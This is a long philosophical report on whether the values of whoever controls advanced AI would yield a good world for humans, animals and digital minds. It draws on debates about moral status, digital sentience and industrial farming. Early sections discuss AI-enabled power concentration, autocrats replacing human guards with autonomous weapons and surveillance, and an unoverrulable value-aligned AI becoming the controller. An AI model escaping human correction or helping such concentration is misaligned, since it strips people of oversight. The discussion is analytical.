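# Whether the values of those who control advanced technology would produce a good world for all beings, including animals

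## The question and its terms

If a person, a group or a machine gained lasting control over very powerful technology, the lives of humans, animals and artificial minds would depend largely on what the controller valued. Whether such a world would be good for everyone in it is a new form of an old question in political philosophy. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up because AI may make such control possible.

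The better-known problem of AI alignment mostly concerns how to build systems that do what people intend. Even if engineers solve it, somebody still has to decide what to intend, and a machine that carries out instructions perfectly will also carry out careless or callous ones. Wiblin, who interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill in February 2026, notes that the people working to build superintelligent AI have paid surprisingly little attention to what a good world would look like once it exists.

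According to one simple argument, removing practical limits would be enough to produce a good world, because so much past cruelty was profitable. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the AI alignment researcher Herd (2026) gives the examples of the Belgian king Leopold II, who brutalised the Congo for its rubber, and Russian nobles, who would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs. A ruler whose machines can make anything has no use for forced labour or other people's land. Herd concludes that how such a ruler treated subjects would depend entirely on the ruler's preferences, which he expects to be mostly benign.

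MacAskill (2025), by contrast, argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, that slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishments came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. Often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Modern wealth has arrived together with industrial farming, in which tens of billions of animals a year live in misery. If MacAskill is right, abundance leaves the main cause of such harms in place. It is hard to tell from the evidence which of the two accounts is right, because people who profit from a practice tend to acquire beliefs that excuse it, as American slaveholders did when they described themselves as fatherly protectors. Few historical cases show whether such beliefs fade once nobody profits from them.

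### Why rulers have needed other people

No ruler has ever held power alone. Hume observed in the eighteenth century, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, that the governed always have force on their side, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this was true even of despots, since a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle but had to persuade his guards to follow him. Rulers have also depended on their subjects' work, which gave them some reason to keep their subjects alive and fed.

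AI could supply both the guards and the workers. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the point about guards in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that the medical historian Magee quotes, he writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". The Decoder lists four tools that he thinks could free autocrats from this dependence: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI. An autonomous weapon does not desert or refuse to fire unless its makers have designed it to.

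Losing that check would not necessarily make rulers crueller. Herd argues that fear of overthrow drove much of the brutality of past rulers, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have that fear. But people would then depend on the ruler's goodwill to a degree that few have experienced. Animals are already in a similar position, because no government has ever needed their consent. The treatment of pigs, for example, has depended on what their owners wanted and what it cost.

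### Controllers, machines and moral patients

In this report, "the controller" means the person, group or AI system whose decisions determine how the world uses advanced technology. The controller could be a president, a company's board, a coalition of states or an electorate. "Advanced technology" mainly means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

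An advanced AI system might be obedient, putting its controller's wishes directly into effect, or value-aligned, acting on good values of its own and refusing some instructions. A value-aligned system that can refuse shares control with the people instructing it, and one that nobody could overrule would itself be the controller. Herd thinks the first AGIs are fairly likely to be obedient, so he takes the character of whoever instructs them very seriously.

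According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A moral patient is any being with that status, whether or not it can act morally itself, and a newborn baby is the usual example. A being that matters only because of how its treatment affects others does not have moral status. Kant, for example, held that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat other people. On that view, animals have no claim of their own, and the objection to cruelty would lose most of its force if machines slaughtered them out of sight and nobody's character suffered.

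People have long disputed what gives a being moral status. One leading candidate is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Most people assume that dogs and pigs are sentient, but nobody knows whether a digital mind, one that runs on computers, would be. Digital minds might come to include AI systems and uploaded copies of human minds. The wider class of post-human beings includes both of these, along with biologically enhanced people. Post-human beings descend from humans or owe their existence to them, but have capacities beyond those of present humans.

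A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society takes into account. Moral status concerns the being itself, but the circle depends on who is judging, so a circle can leave out beings that have moral status or include beings that lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people have routinely denied the moral status of foreigners, racial minorities, women and the physically disabled.

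### The mildly kind controller

Much of the argument is easier to follow if we imagine a man of ordinary decency. He loves his dog and pays for her operations without complaint. He eats meat most days and seldom thinks about where it comes from. He gives about 1 percent of his income to charity and wishes strangers no harm. He somehow acquires an obedient superintelligence, which gives him control of all the world's output.

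His character is ordinary. Herd observes that powerful people usually care for pets and children and attempt charitable works, and that the average person gives little to strangers but rarely nothing. His means, however, are unprecedented. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP, that no company earns as much as 1 percent, and that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them another $3 a day would cost roughly $880 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of what the world produces. He could therefore at least double their incomes without giving away a larger share than he did before.

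His dinner raises a harder problem. He doesn't want to hurt pigs, and he might tell the AI to invent a perfect substitute for pork if the idea occurred to him. But he might just as easily ask for more pork at a lower price. Herd puts a good deal of hope in the honest and extremely competent adviser that such a man would have. The adviser could describe a pig's life to him, but only if he asked or if its makers had built it to raise the subject unprompted.

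### Starting values, change and permanence

Predictions about a ruler who controls advanced technology often fail to distinguish between what he values when he takes control, how those values change while he holds power, and whether anyone, including him, can still change them later. Knowing one of these tells us little without the others. A callous ruler who softens over a century and keeps his decisions reversible may leave a better world than a kind ruler who, in his first week, orders his AI to preserve his current ideals forever. The kind ruler would have caused lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the values that guide a society anymore.

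Herd's forecast depends on three claims. He grants that the powerful start out with a modestly worse temperament than average. He then argues that secure power improves people, contrary to the saying that power corrupts, because a ruler who has nothing to fear and a truthful adviser has little reason to stay defensive and is unlikely to stay deceived. He adds that rulers are unlikely to bind their future selves, since that would mean giving up freedom. From these claims he estimates a 90 to 99 percent chance of good or very good results under a single ruler, and a 1 to 10 percent chance of very bad ones.

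These figures are one writer's estimates, with no experiment or data series behind them, and Herd calls his uncertainty large. They also depend on the middle claim, because without the improvement he expects from secure power, the forecast rests on the starting temperament of the powerful, which he rates below average. His opponent in the debate, who writes as cousin_it, expects terrible outcomes from rule by one or a few people, even if AI faithfully does what they intend.

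Herd's hope rests partly on reflection, which means revising one's values in light of facts, arguments and consistency. He expects that most people who reflected for long enough would reach roughly the same tolerant concern for everyone's welfare, with a large allowance for their own projects. Philosophers call such agreement convergence. Claiming that people would converge is stronger than claiming that they would improve, because two rulers might each become more thoughtful by their own standards and still hold very different values.

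Keeping the questions separate also makes evidence easier to judge. A survey of attitudes to animals is relevant to starting values, and a study of how people behave after promotion is relevant to how power affects them. Neither is very informative about permanence, which depends on technology and institutions as well as character.

### Three measures of a good world

Herd counts an outcome as good if it would win high overall approval, both from those who live in it and from many of the most thoughtful people alive now. This test works reasonably well for human adults, but poorly for a hen, which cannot give an opinion, or a digital mind designed to approve.

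A more direct standard is total welfare, the good in every life minus the bad. Utilitarians take moral patients into account in this way. Another standard is the absence of severe suffering. People who put this first worry most about s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and do not accept that pleasure elsewhere makes up for agony. A third is respect for rights, which rules out doing certain things to a being with moral status even when they would raise total welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes reasons of this sort as prior to the calculation of the best overall consequences and able to clash with it.

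MacAskill gives a case in which these standards lead to different judgments. He imagines humans owning digital beings who enjoy their lives and want to do their work, and suggests that owning them might still be wrong. Suppose the mildly kind controller wants a workforce, and his AI offers him three plans, each using sentient digital minds. Let a contented life score +10 and a life of severe suffering −1,000. All numbers are invented for illustration.

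| Plan | Minds created | Their position | Minds that suffer severely | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 1 trillion | property | 1 million | about 10 trillion |
| Careful production | 100 billion | property | none | 1 trillion |
| Free labour | 10 billion | may refuse work or leave | 1,000 | about 100 billion |

Mass production yields the most total welfare, ten times as much as its nearest rival. Someone most concerned with severe suffering would choose careful production, the only plan under which nobody suffers severely. A defender of rights would choose free labour, because the other plans turn beings with moral status into property, however contented they are. He would regret the suffering of the thousand minds under free labour, but could regard it as a misfortune that wrongs no one if it was accidental and the controller did what he could to help.

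Giving suffering some extra weight in the sum does not remove the disagreement. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness, but in this example the weight would have to reach about 9,000 before careful production overtook mass production. The sum can also be disputed on what philosophers call critical-level views, which hold that a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it falls short. With the threshold at 12, every contented mind in the table would count as −2, and the order of the three plans would reverse.

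None of these standards requires belief in objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that readers who reject such facts can take "correct" values to mean the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. A good world also doesn't have to be the best possible one. MacAskill describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with little suffering among animals or artificial minds, and argues that even this might achieve only a small part of what the future could hold. Most people would still call that world good, and it is far from certain that the mildly kind controller would produce it.

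These standards differ less about what is bad than about what is good. Industrial animal farming causes severe suffering on an enormous scale, and it violates animals' rights if they have any. It may also be bad by the standard of total welfare, since MacAskill thinks the suffering it directly causes could outweigh most or all of the gains humans have made in their own wellbeing. All of these judgments depend on pigs and hens having moral status.

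## Which beings count morally, and whether some could count for more

A mildly kind controller owes a pig something only if the pig's suffering matters for its own sake. Most people think it does, but not very much. Some philosophers consider giving animals' suffering so little weight a prejudice. Their strongest opponents reply that loyalty to our own species needs no justification, or that moral status comes in degrees. Advanced technology makes this old dispute more important, because whatever entitles humans to discount pigs might also entitle a superior being to discount humans.

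Whether a being counts at all, how much welfare it can have, and how much weight its welfare should get are separate questions. Most of us would save a child from a fire before a mouse. We could explain that choice by saying that the mouse doesn't matter, that it has less to lose, or that its losses matter less than equal losses to a child. These explanations lead to different conclusions about pigs, which may have a great deal to lose.

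### Equal consideration and animal rights

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer starts from suffering. His argument has three premises:

1. Any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Interests of equal strength deserve equal consideration, whoever has them.
3. Pigs can suffer.

If these claims are true, a pig's pain matters as much as equally bad pain in a human. Pigs and humans can still be treated differently because their interests differ. A pig has no use for a vote, for example. A slap that makes a baby scream may hardly hurt a horse, so slapping the baby is worse, but only because it causes more pain.

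Few scientists now deny that pigs can suffer. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, recall that the zoologist Donald Griffin was widely dismissed around 1981 for discussing animal awareness. By 2012, a group of prominent neuroscientists had declared that humans are not the only animals with the neurological equipment for consciousness. Anthis and Paez also explain why sentience should matter to someone deciding what to do, who must consider how each option would affect others. Any sentient being can be made better or worse off by that choice. This reasoning shows only that pigs count, and Anthis and Paez note that someone could accept it and still think humans count for more.

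Singer's claim that equal interests deserve equal consideration rules that out, and it is much more controversial. He defends it by comparing the alternative with racism and sexism, which also discount people's interests because of the group they belong to. An opponent might answer that humans differ from pigs in important ways because they can talk, make plans and reason about right and wrong, but newborn babies can do none of these things, and some people with profound intellectual disabilities never will. Any capacity demanding enough to exclude every pig will exclude some humans too, so either those humans matter less or the capacity isn't what makes suffering matter. Jeremy Bentham argued much the same in 1789. He observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant, and proposed asking whether animals can suffer rather than whether they can reason.

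This argument could also lead someone to lower the status of some humans rather than raise that of pigs. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer himself proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that also covers animals. Giving up that belief is a serious drawback because, as Arneson (1999) observes in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, nearly everyone affirms that all humans have equal basic status.

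Equal consideration could also permit harming pigs, because if enough people enjoyed pork, their pleasure could in principle outweigh the pigs' suffering. The American philosopher Tom Regan wanted to rule this out. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that a person's basic value cannot depend on talent or usefulness, because some people would then be worth less than others. He thought this value comes from being the "subject of a life", with beliefs, desires, memories, a sense of the future and a welfare of one's own. In his view, pigs are subjects of a life too, so they have the same inherent value as humans, and nobody may treat them merely as a resource, however many people would benefit.

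Regan was most confident about mammals at least a year old. Farmers slaughter most pigs at around six months, so the pigs a controller eats would usually be younger than that, but Regan would have given them the benefit of the doubt, as he did human infants. He also imagined an overloaded lifeboat carrying four people and a dog, and concluded that the dog should go overboard because it would lose less by dying. He thought the same would be true if a million dogs had to drown to save the four people. Critics have questioned what equal value means if it permits this. Regan could answer that everyone in the boat already faces death, whereas a farmer puts the pig in danger for somebody else's benefit.

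### Loyalty to our own species

Singer and Regan both look for some feature that gives a being its moral claim. Bernard Williams rejected that search in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, which Grau (2016) reconstructs in *A Sensible Speciesism?* Williams starts from the premise that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to it. Human beings matter more to us, and he thinks that is reason enough to favor them. If a philosopher proposes that rationality or sentience is what really counts, we can ask why. If the answer is that we value these things, the same is true of being human. If the answer is that they are simply better, the philosopher has brought back a cosmic scale of importance that few modern thinkers would defend openly.

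Some moral theorists try to avoid this difficulty by imagining an impartial observer who feels everyone's suffering. Williams replied that such an observer would experience an unendurable nightmare and might well want to annihilate the planet. He thought that human life, rather than anything outside it, already gives us reasons to extend our sympathy to animals.

Williams also imagined aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. People who judge beings only by their capacities might feel obliged to help the aliens get rid of us. Williams thought most of us would see the point of resisting, much as a people might defend its culture against a stronger neighbour. He knew that group loyalty had often been used to excuse violence, but he didn't think this discredited every form of loyalty.

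According to Grau, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also cite race as a basic reason and refuse to justify it further. Savulescu adds that one can appeal to the badness of suffering without believing in a cosmic order. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work. Grau argues that racists have mostly offered bad justifications, while concern for humans as humans runs too deep to rest on anything else. That may be true, but how deeply people hold an attitude is weak evidence that it is fair to those it leaves out.

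Jeff McMahan, a former student of Williams, gives a more damaging reply in his memoir *Bernard Williams*. He grants that a special relationship can strengthen our reasons to help someone. A father has much more reason to rescue his own child than a stranger's. But it would be absurd to think that he has much less reason not to kill the stranger's child than his own. McMahan adds that belonging to the same species is a weak tie, closer to sharing a race than to being a parent. If McMahan is right, Williams can explain why the controller should rescue a human before a pig, but not why the controller may confine and kill the pig for food. Grau, who defends Williams, also finds the moral arguments against factory farming utterly convincing.

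Loyalty to humans does not have to exclude all other beings. *Slandering Speciesism*, a paper that defends the preference for humans, points out that people have regarded being human as sufficient for the moral status we have, but never as necessary. Most viewers of *Star Wars* would accept the aliens in its cantina as moral equals. Someone who defends this preference could therefore accept a thoughtful digital mind as a moral equal while still denying that status to a pig.

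### Degrees of moral status

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan defends what he takes to be the common view that animals count, but for less than people. He argues that the capacities underlying moral standing come in degrees and that, absent some special explanation, beings with more of them should count for more. People have a much richer mental life than pigs, and pigs than flies, so he ranks people above pigs and pigs above flies.

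Kagan would give a pig's pain less weight than a person's even if the two were equally bad, so his claim is not just that a pig has less to lose. One of his reasons concerns fairness, which many people think requires giving priority to whoever is worse off. Suppose a poor person's life contains 50 units of welfare and a contented mouse's life contains 1. If the two have equal status, the mouse has the stronger claim to our help, although it is doing as well as a mouse can. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that claims of fairness must depend on status. But someone who gives no priority to the worse off can avoid the absurdity without ranking anyone by status.

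Humans with severe cognitive impairments present a harder problem for Kagan. In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), he suggests that most people are "modal personists" rather than speciesists: they give extra weight to a being that could have been a person, even if it never will be one. This view would place a severely impaired human above an animal with the same abilities but, as Kagan admits, still below other people. Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan had misinterpreted both Singer's argument and the principle of equal consideration.

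Ordinary adults also differ in their mental capacities, so on a strict hierarchy some would have slightly higher status than others. Kagan is willing to call these differences trivial and ignore them in practice. He has also proposed that, because people could not manage a finer scale, moral status has only a few levels, with all ordinary adults on the same one.

His method is open to doubt because it relies so heavily on what seems plausible to people who eat animals and live among others who do. We tend to underestimate what animals can feel, and admitting that they matter more would require us to change how we live. There is also a risk of counting the same difference twice. If a person loses more by dying because her mind is richer, the size of the loss already reflects that richness, and multiplying it by her higher status needs a further reason.

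Even if Kagan is right, his view does not support modern farming. He calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". Giving animals a lower status makes less difference than one might expect, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a pig suffers 10 units a day for 180 days, a total of 1,800 units, and provides 200 meals, each giving half a unit more pleasure than the best alternative. The diners gain 100 units. If a pig's welfare has a fifth of the weight of a human's, its suffering still counts for 360 units. The weight would have to fall below 6 percent for the diners' pleasure to outweigh the pig's suffering.

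### The pig, the infant and the bee

These views differ most clearly when we apply them to particular beings. A human infant cannot reason or make plans, but it can feel pain and will normally grow into a person. Bees can learn, remember, and find their way home over long distances, but nobody knows whether they feel anything.

| View | Pig | Human infant | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration (Singer) | Its pain matters as much as equal human pain | Its pain matters as much as equal pain in a pig | Counts equally if it can suffer, but may have little at stake |
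| Animal rights (Regan) | Nobody may use it as a mere resource | Nobody may use it as a mere resource | Probably not the subject of a life |
| Species loyalty (Williams) | Has a claim on our sympathy | Has the special claim of a fellow human | Has at most a faint claim on our sympathy |
| Graded status (Kagan) | Counts, but for less than a person | Gains status from the person it can become | Counts for very little, if at all |

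The infant is the easiest case for Williams. Singer gives no weight to the infant's species, so he has to rely on its pain, its future and its parents' feelings, which many readers find inadequate. Equal consideration and animal rights give the pig strong protection, and the other two views give it some. The bee's standing is unclear under all four views, largely because we know so little about its experience.

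Being unsure whether the bee is sentient is different from believing that it counts for little. If there is a 10 percent chance that bees can suffer, the controller can multiply the possible pain from his pesticide by 10 percent to get a single figure for planning. The pesticide still either causes them pain or does not, because the 10 percent measures the uncertainty rather than how sentient a bee is.

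### Digital minds and very small probabilities

The same problem is worse with computers. Some theories of consciousness hold that a mind depends on how a system processes information, in which case a suitable program could be sentient. Others tie experience to a living body or to the biology of neurons. Both kinds of theory are hard to test on AI systems because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so a language model could produce a moving description of pain whether or not it felt any.

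Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, but they note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers appear to imply that some extremely simple programs are conscious too. A theory that implies a sophisticated AI is conscious might therefore imply the same of a great deal of ordinary software.

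Shulman and Bostrom endorse a rule that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. This rule would forbid those who control advanced technology to ignore a digital mind's suffering just because the mind is digital, but they would need some other way to tell whether it is suffering.

Sebo (2025) argues in *The moral circle* that any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally deserves some consideration, even if we aren't certain it matters. He thinks this includes invertebrates and AI systems. We already accept similar reasoning about people. A demolition crew who thought there was a 1 percent chance someone was asleep in a building would have to look inside before knocking it down.

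It is hard to say how much consideration each being is due. One natural method is to multiply the chance that a being is sentient by the welfare at stake and by the number of such beings. Anthis and Paez put the human population at around 8 billion and the number of insects and other tiny wild animals at over a quintillion (10^18). Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that these animals are sentient, and that each, if sentient, has a ten-thousandth of a human's capacity for welfare. Their expected claim would then equal that of a trillion humans, about 125 times the human population, so on these figures whoever controls the technology should devote themselves almost entirely to these animals.

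If the chance of sentience is only one in a million, their claim falls to that of 100 million humans, or just over 1 percent of humanity. The controller's whole policy would depend on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. Large enough numbers can also make up for almost any doubt. An engineer might claim that a data centre runs 10^24 simple processes, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sentient and, if sentient, with as much at stake as an insect. Together, these processes would also have the expected claim of 100 million humans. There is no settled way to count processes, so someone else could count a thousand times as many in the same machine.

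The total also doesn't show how likely the effort is to be wasted. If the processes are alike, probably either all of them feel something or none do, so a controller who diverted resources to them would almost certainly help nobody. With an unfamiliar program, he might not even know whether its feelings, if it had any, were pleasant or painful, and so whether shutting it down would end misery or cut short a happy life.

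He could decide to ignore any chance of sentience below one in 10,000, but this rule would have odd results. The insects in the example would have no claim at all if their chance were slightly below that threshold, yet at 1.1 in 10,000 they would have the claim of 11 billion humans, more than all of humanity. If there were a million very different kinds of program, each with an independent one in 20,000 chance of being sentient, he would also ignore every kind, although we should expect about 50 of them to be sentient.

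In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a less mechanical approach. He asks whether the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility. If it does, society should consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk, with panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, helping to decide. On this approach, the size of an imaginary population is not enough to make a remote speculation urgent. However, "proportionate" has no exact meaning, and the citizens may share the ordinary human bias against unfamiliar minds. Someone who controlled the technology alone would also not have to consult them.

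Extreme cases give us good reason not to decide every question by multiplying probabilities by stakes, but a much weaker reason to neglect realistic risks, especially when precautions are easy to take. They don't justify ignoring pigs, because there is little doubt that pigs can suffer.

### Status above that of persons

Some post-human beings might have a much stronger claim to moral consideration than a bee or a pig. A digital mind, for example, might understand morality far better than we do and have deeper relationships and a richer awareness. People who rank humans above pigs because humans have greater capacities may have to rank such a mind above humans. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient.

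Kagan accepts that some beings could count for more than humans, and finds this humbling but not unacceptable. Other philosophers worry more about what higher status would permit. Most people approve of surgeons repairing human hearts with valves from pigs, but few would approve of killing one person to repair another's heart. If some beings stood morally above us as we supposedly stand above pigs, they might be permitted to sacrifice some of us to save their own lives. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans therefore have moral reason not to create such post-human beings.

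The main reply is that moral status does not increase beyond a threshold. Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) is the best-known defence of this view. Roughly, a being that can recognise moral reasons and hold itself accountable to them is a person, and no additional ability makes it more of one. Similarly, everyone who reaches voting age gets one vote, however wise they are. The threshold view fits our belief that people of unequal intelligence are moral equals, and it would make humans the moral equals of far more capable beings.

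Kagan argues that if greater capacities raise moral status all the way from flies to apes, it would be surprising if they stopped doing so at the range where ordinary humans happen to fall. It would be equally surprising if the people describing the hierarchy happened to be at the top of it. A threshold based on moral reasoning would also exclude infants unless their potential counted. And a post-human philosopher might discover a second threshold, well above human reach, and have equally sincere reasons for thinking it important.

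Setting the threshold at sentience would avoid the suspicion of self-interest. But pigs would then have the same status as humans.

Thomas Douglas, in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013), thinks Buchanan's reply fails, but he is less alarmed than Agar. Unenhanced humans might lose some of their protection against being permissibly harmed, but the new beings would have more protection, so the overall distribution need not be worse. This may be little comfort to the unenhanced humans, but it challenges the assumption that a loss for them settles the question.

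The earlier figures suggest that higher status need not be a licence to mistreat beings of lower status. Suppose a post-human being counted for five times as much as a human, just as the human counted for five times as much as the pig. If it kept a human in conditions that caused 1,800 units of suffering to obtain 100 units of pleasure, its pleasure would have a weight of 500, so the farm would still be wrong. The real danger is in emergencies where the life or sanity of a being of higher status is also at stake, because a hierarchy might then require humans to give way.

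### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Digital minds could have overwhelming claims to resources even if their moral status were no higher than ours. A doctor with enough of a drug for only one patient may give it to someone who would gain 20 years of life rather than someone who would gain a month, because it would do more good, without thinking the first patient is a superior being. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Robert Nozick called such a being a "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone else to it.

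Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could achieve such efficiency. Several depend only on hardware. Software is easy to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow enormously within a human lifetime. They would need no food or housing, and if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. They might also think faster. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do, so they might have thousands of years of experience in a single calendar year.

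Digital minds might also have more welfare than humans because of what they are like. Evolution gave humans pleasure and pain to keep them alive and reproducing, so boredom soon dulls our enjoyments. Our worst pains may also be more intense than our best pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Someone designing a digital mind would be free of these constraints. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the designer could create minds with easily satisfied wishes, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Digital minds might also surpass us in achievement or friendship, so philosophers who value these more than pleasure would face the same problem.

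The size of a mind also matters. If welfare increases more slowly than the resources needed to build bigger minds, the most efficient way to produce welfare would be to create vast numbers of tiny minds, and insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humans. If welfare increases faster than those resources, a few giant minds would be best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly human size were optimal.

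The list mixes two situations that *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* distinguishes. In one, a single mind gains more than a human would from the same resources. In the other, many minds together gain more. The difference matters to people who refuse to add up small benefits across many minds. They might let one person keep a kidney even if giving it up would bring a trillion minds a moment's pleasure each, yet still give weight to a single mind's potential loss of ten thousand happy years.

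Whether anyone ought to create super-beneficiaries is a separate question. Some philosophers hold that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people, so nobody wrongs digital minds by not creating them. A strict version of this view would also imply that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most people reject. The view also offers little help once the digital minds exist, since they then have interests of their own.

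At that point a simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity perish if it was no longer useful. Most people would call that monstrous and say that humans may keep what they own. But Shulman and Bostrom show that widely supported principles could produce a similar result more slowly. For example, if a government distributes an annual basic income of $10 trillion equally among 8 billion people, each receives $1,250. If a trillion digital minds then become citizens, each payment falls to about $10, which might keep a cheap digital mind running but would not feed a human. Humans would also have less than 1 percent of the votes in elections.

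Restricting the copying of digital minds would help, and would not necessarily be unjust. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would surely regulate the machine. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a bargain in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans receive 0.01 percent. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might like it nearly as much as keeping everything, provided that digital labour had made the world astronomically richer. If output grew a millionfold, the human share would be a hundred times what the whole world produces now.

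### What consistency requires

Under such a bargain, humans would belong to a minority with modest abilities and needs that take many resources to meet, asking a far more capable majority of digital minds to leave it a small share. Humans could not safely appeal to their intelligence, because the digital minds would be more intelligent. They could appeal to loyalty, but the digital minds might be loyal to one another. They would do better to argue that any being that can suffer has a strong claim against serious harm, even if others count for more or could make better use of its resources.

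This argument covers pigs without requiring that they have equal status, just as the bargain does not require the digital minds to regard humans as equals. Someone who accepts Kagan's hierarchy could endorse the argument, as could someone who shares Williams's attachment to humanity but agrees with McMahan about harm. But no one can consistently expect such restraint from superior beings while holding that animals' lesser capacities leave them with no serious claims.

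Humans might try to base their share on bargaining power instead. They could settle the terms while they still controlled the machines, whereas pigs could never bargain with humans. Shulman and Bostrom warn that moral theories based on bargaining power come dangerously close to "might makes right" and offer no guidance to people who want to help the weak. Such theories would also give humans little reason to expect to keep their share once the digital minds were strong enough to take it.

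## What the human record with animals shows

Farmed animals can't organize against the people who keep them, so farms are the closest thing we have to a test of how people treat beings wholly in their power. The test is imperfect because no single person chose modern farming, and competition can bankrupt a farmer who spends more on his animals than his rivals do. Someone who controlled the world's output wouldn't face that competition, but would probably have grown up eating food from those farms.

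### How many animals, and how they live

In 2024 people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That is nearly 11 animals per person, and most were chickens. The total grew by 1.85 percent that year, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. The total excludes some deaths, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

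The FAO records fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many are killed. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divides each country's output by the typical weight of each species at slaughter. Its estimate for 2019 is 124 billion farmed fish, with a range of 78 to 171 billion, about nine times the number in 1990. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that the output of farmed aquatic animals, which include shellfish, has passed 100 million tonnes a year for the first time. Fishing kills many more fish than farming does. Fishcount, the project through which Mood publishes her estimates, puts the wild catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year between 2000 and 2019, about half of them for fishmeal and oil.

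The number of farmed animals in factory farms is hard to estimate, partly because the term "factory farm" has no agreed definition. American regulators consider how many animals a farm holds and whether it confines them for at least 45 days a year, but Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) notes that neither criterion measures the space each animal has. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies the moral circle, estimates that 74 percent of the world's farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live in factory farms. It estimates that 99 percent of American livestock did in 2022.

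The American figure rests on a government census of farms. The global figure relies on data from another institute whose methods are unclear, so it could be far from the true number. It also counts only the animals alive on a given day. Farmers usually raise chickens intensively and send most of them to slaughter within two months, so the intensively raised share of animals killed in a year is probably higher than 74 percent.

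People killed 8.6 billion land animals in 1961, the first year of the FAO's figures, according to the advocacy site Plant Based News. The number has since increased tenfold, while the human population has not quite tripled. Nobody has a reliable world count for 1900, so the best evidence for the longer period is the animals' weight. Researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute estimate that the combined weight of domesticated mammals has grown by 400 percent since 1850, while that of wild mammals has fallen by about 70 percent.

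Those estimates leave out chickens, which account for most of the increase in numbers. In 1900 farmers kept chickens mainly for eggs. Historians often date the American broiler industry to 1923, when Cecile Steele, a Delaware farmer, ordered 50 chicks, received 500 by mistake and raised them for meat. It takes more than a hundred chickens to produce as much meat as one beef carcass, so a family that switches from beef to chicken causes many more deaths, usually without thinking about it. The number of pigs slaughtered dropped sharply in 2019 and 2020, the clearest recent fall for any major species. Faunalytics attributes the drop to an outbreak of swine fever in Asia.

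### The idea of a widening circle

These numbers fit badly with a popular account of moral history, in which concern for others widens over time. In the second century, the Stoic philosopher Hierocles pictured each person surrounded by circles of other people, with family closest and owed the strongest duties. In *History of European Morals* (1869), the Irish historian William Lecky used an expanding circle to explain why people in different periods judged the same act so differently, such as gladiators killing each other for sport. He argued that benevolent feeling had spread from the family to the nation and then to humanity, and was beginning to reach animals.

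Singer suggested in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning can lead people to extend their moral concern further than they intended. In his account, altruism began with relatives, but people who live together have to defend their conduct with reasons that others can accept. A man who tells his neighbours that their interests count as much as his own will find it hard to explain why strangers' interests should count for less.

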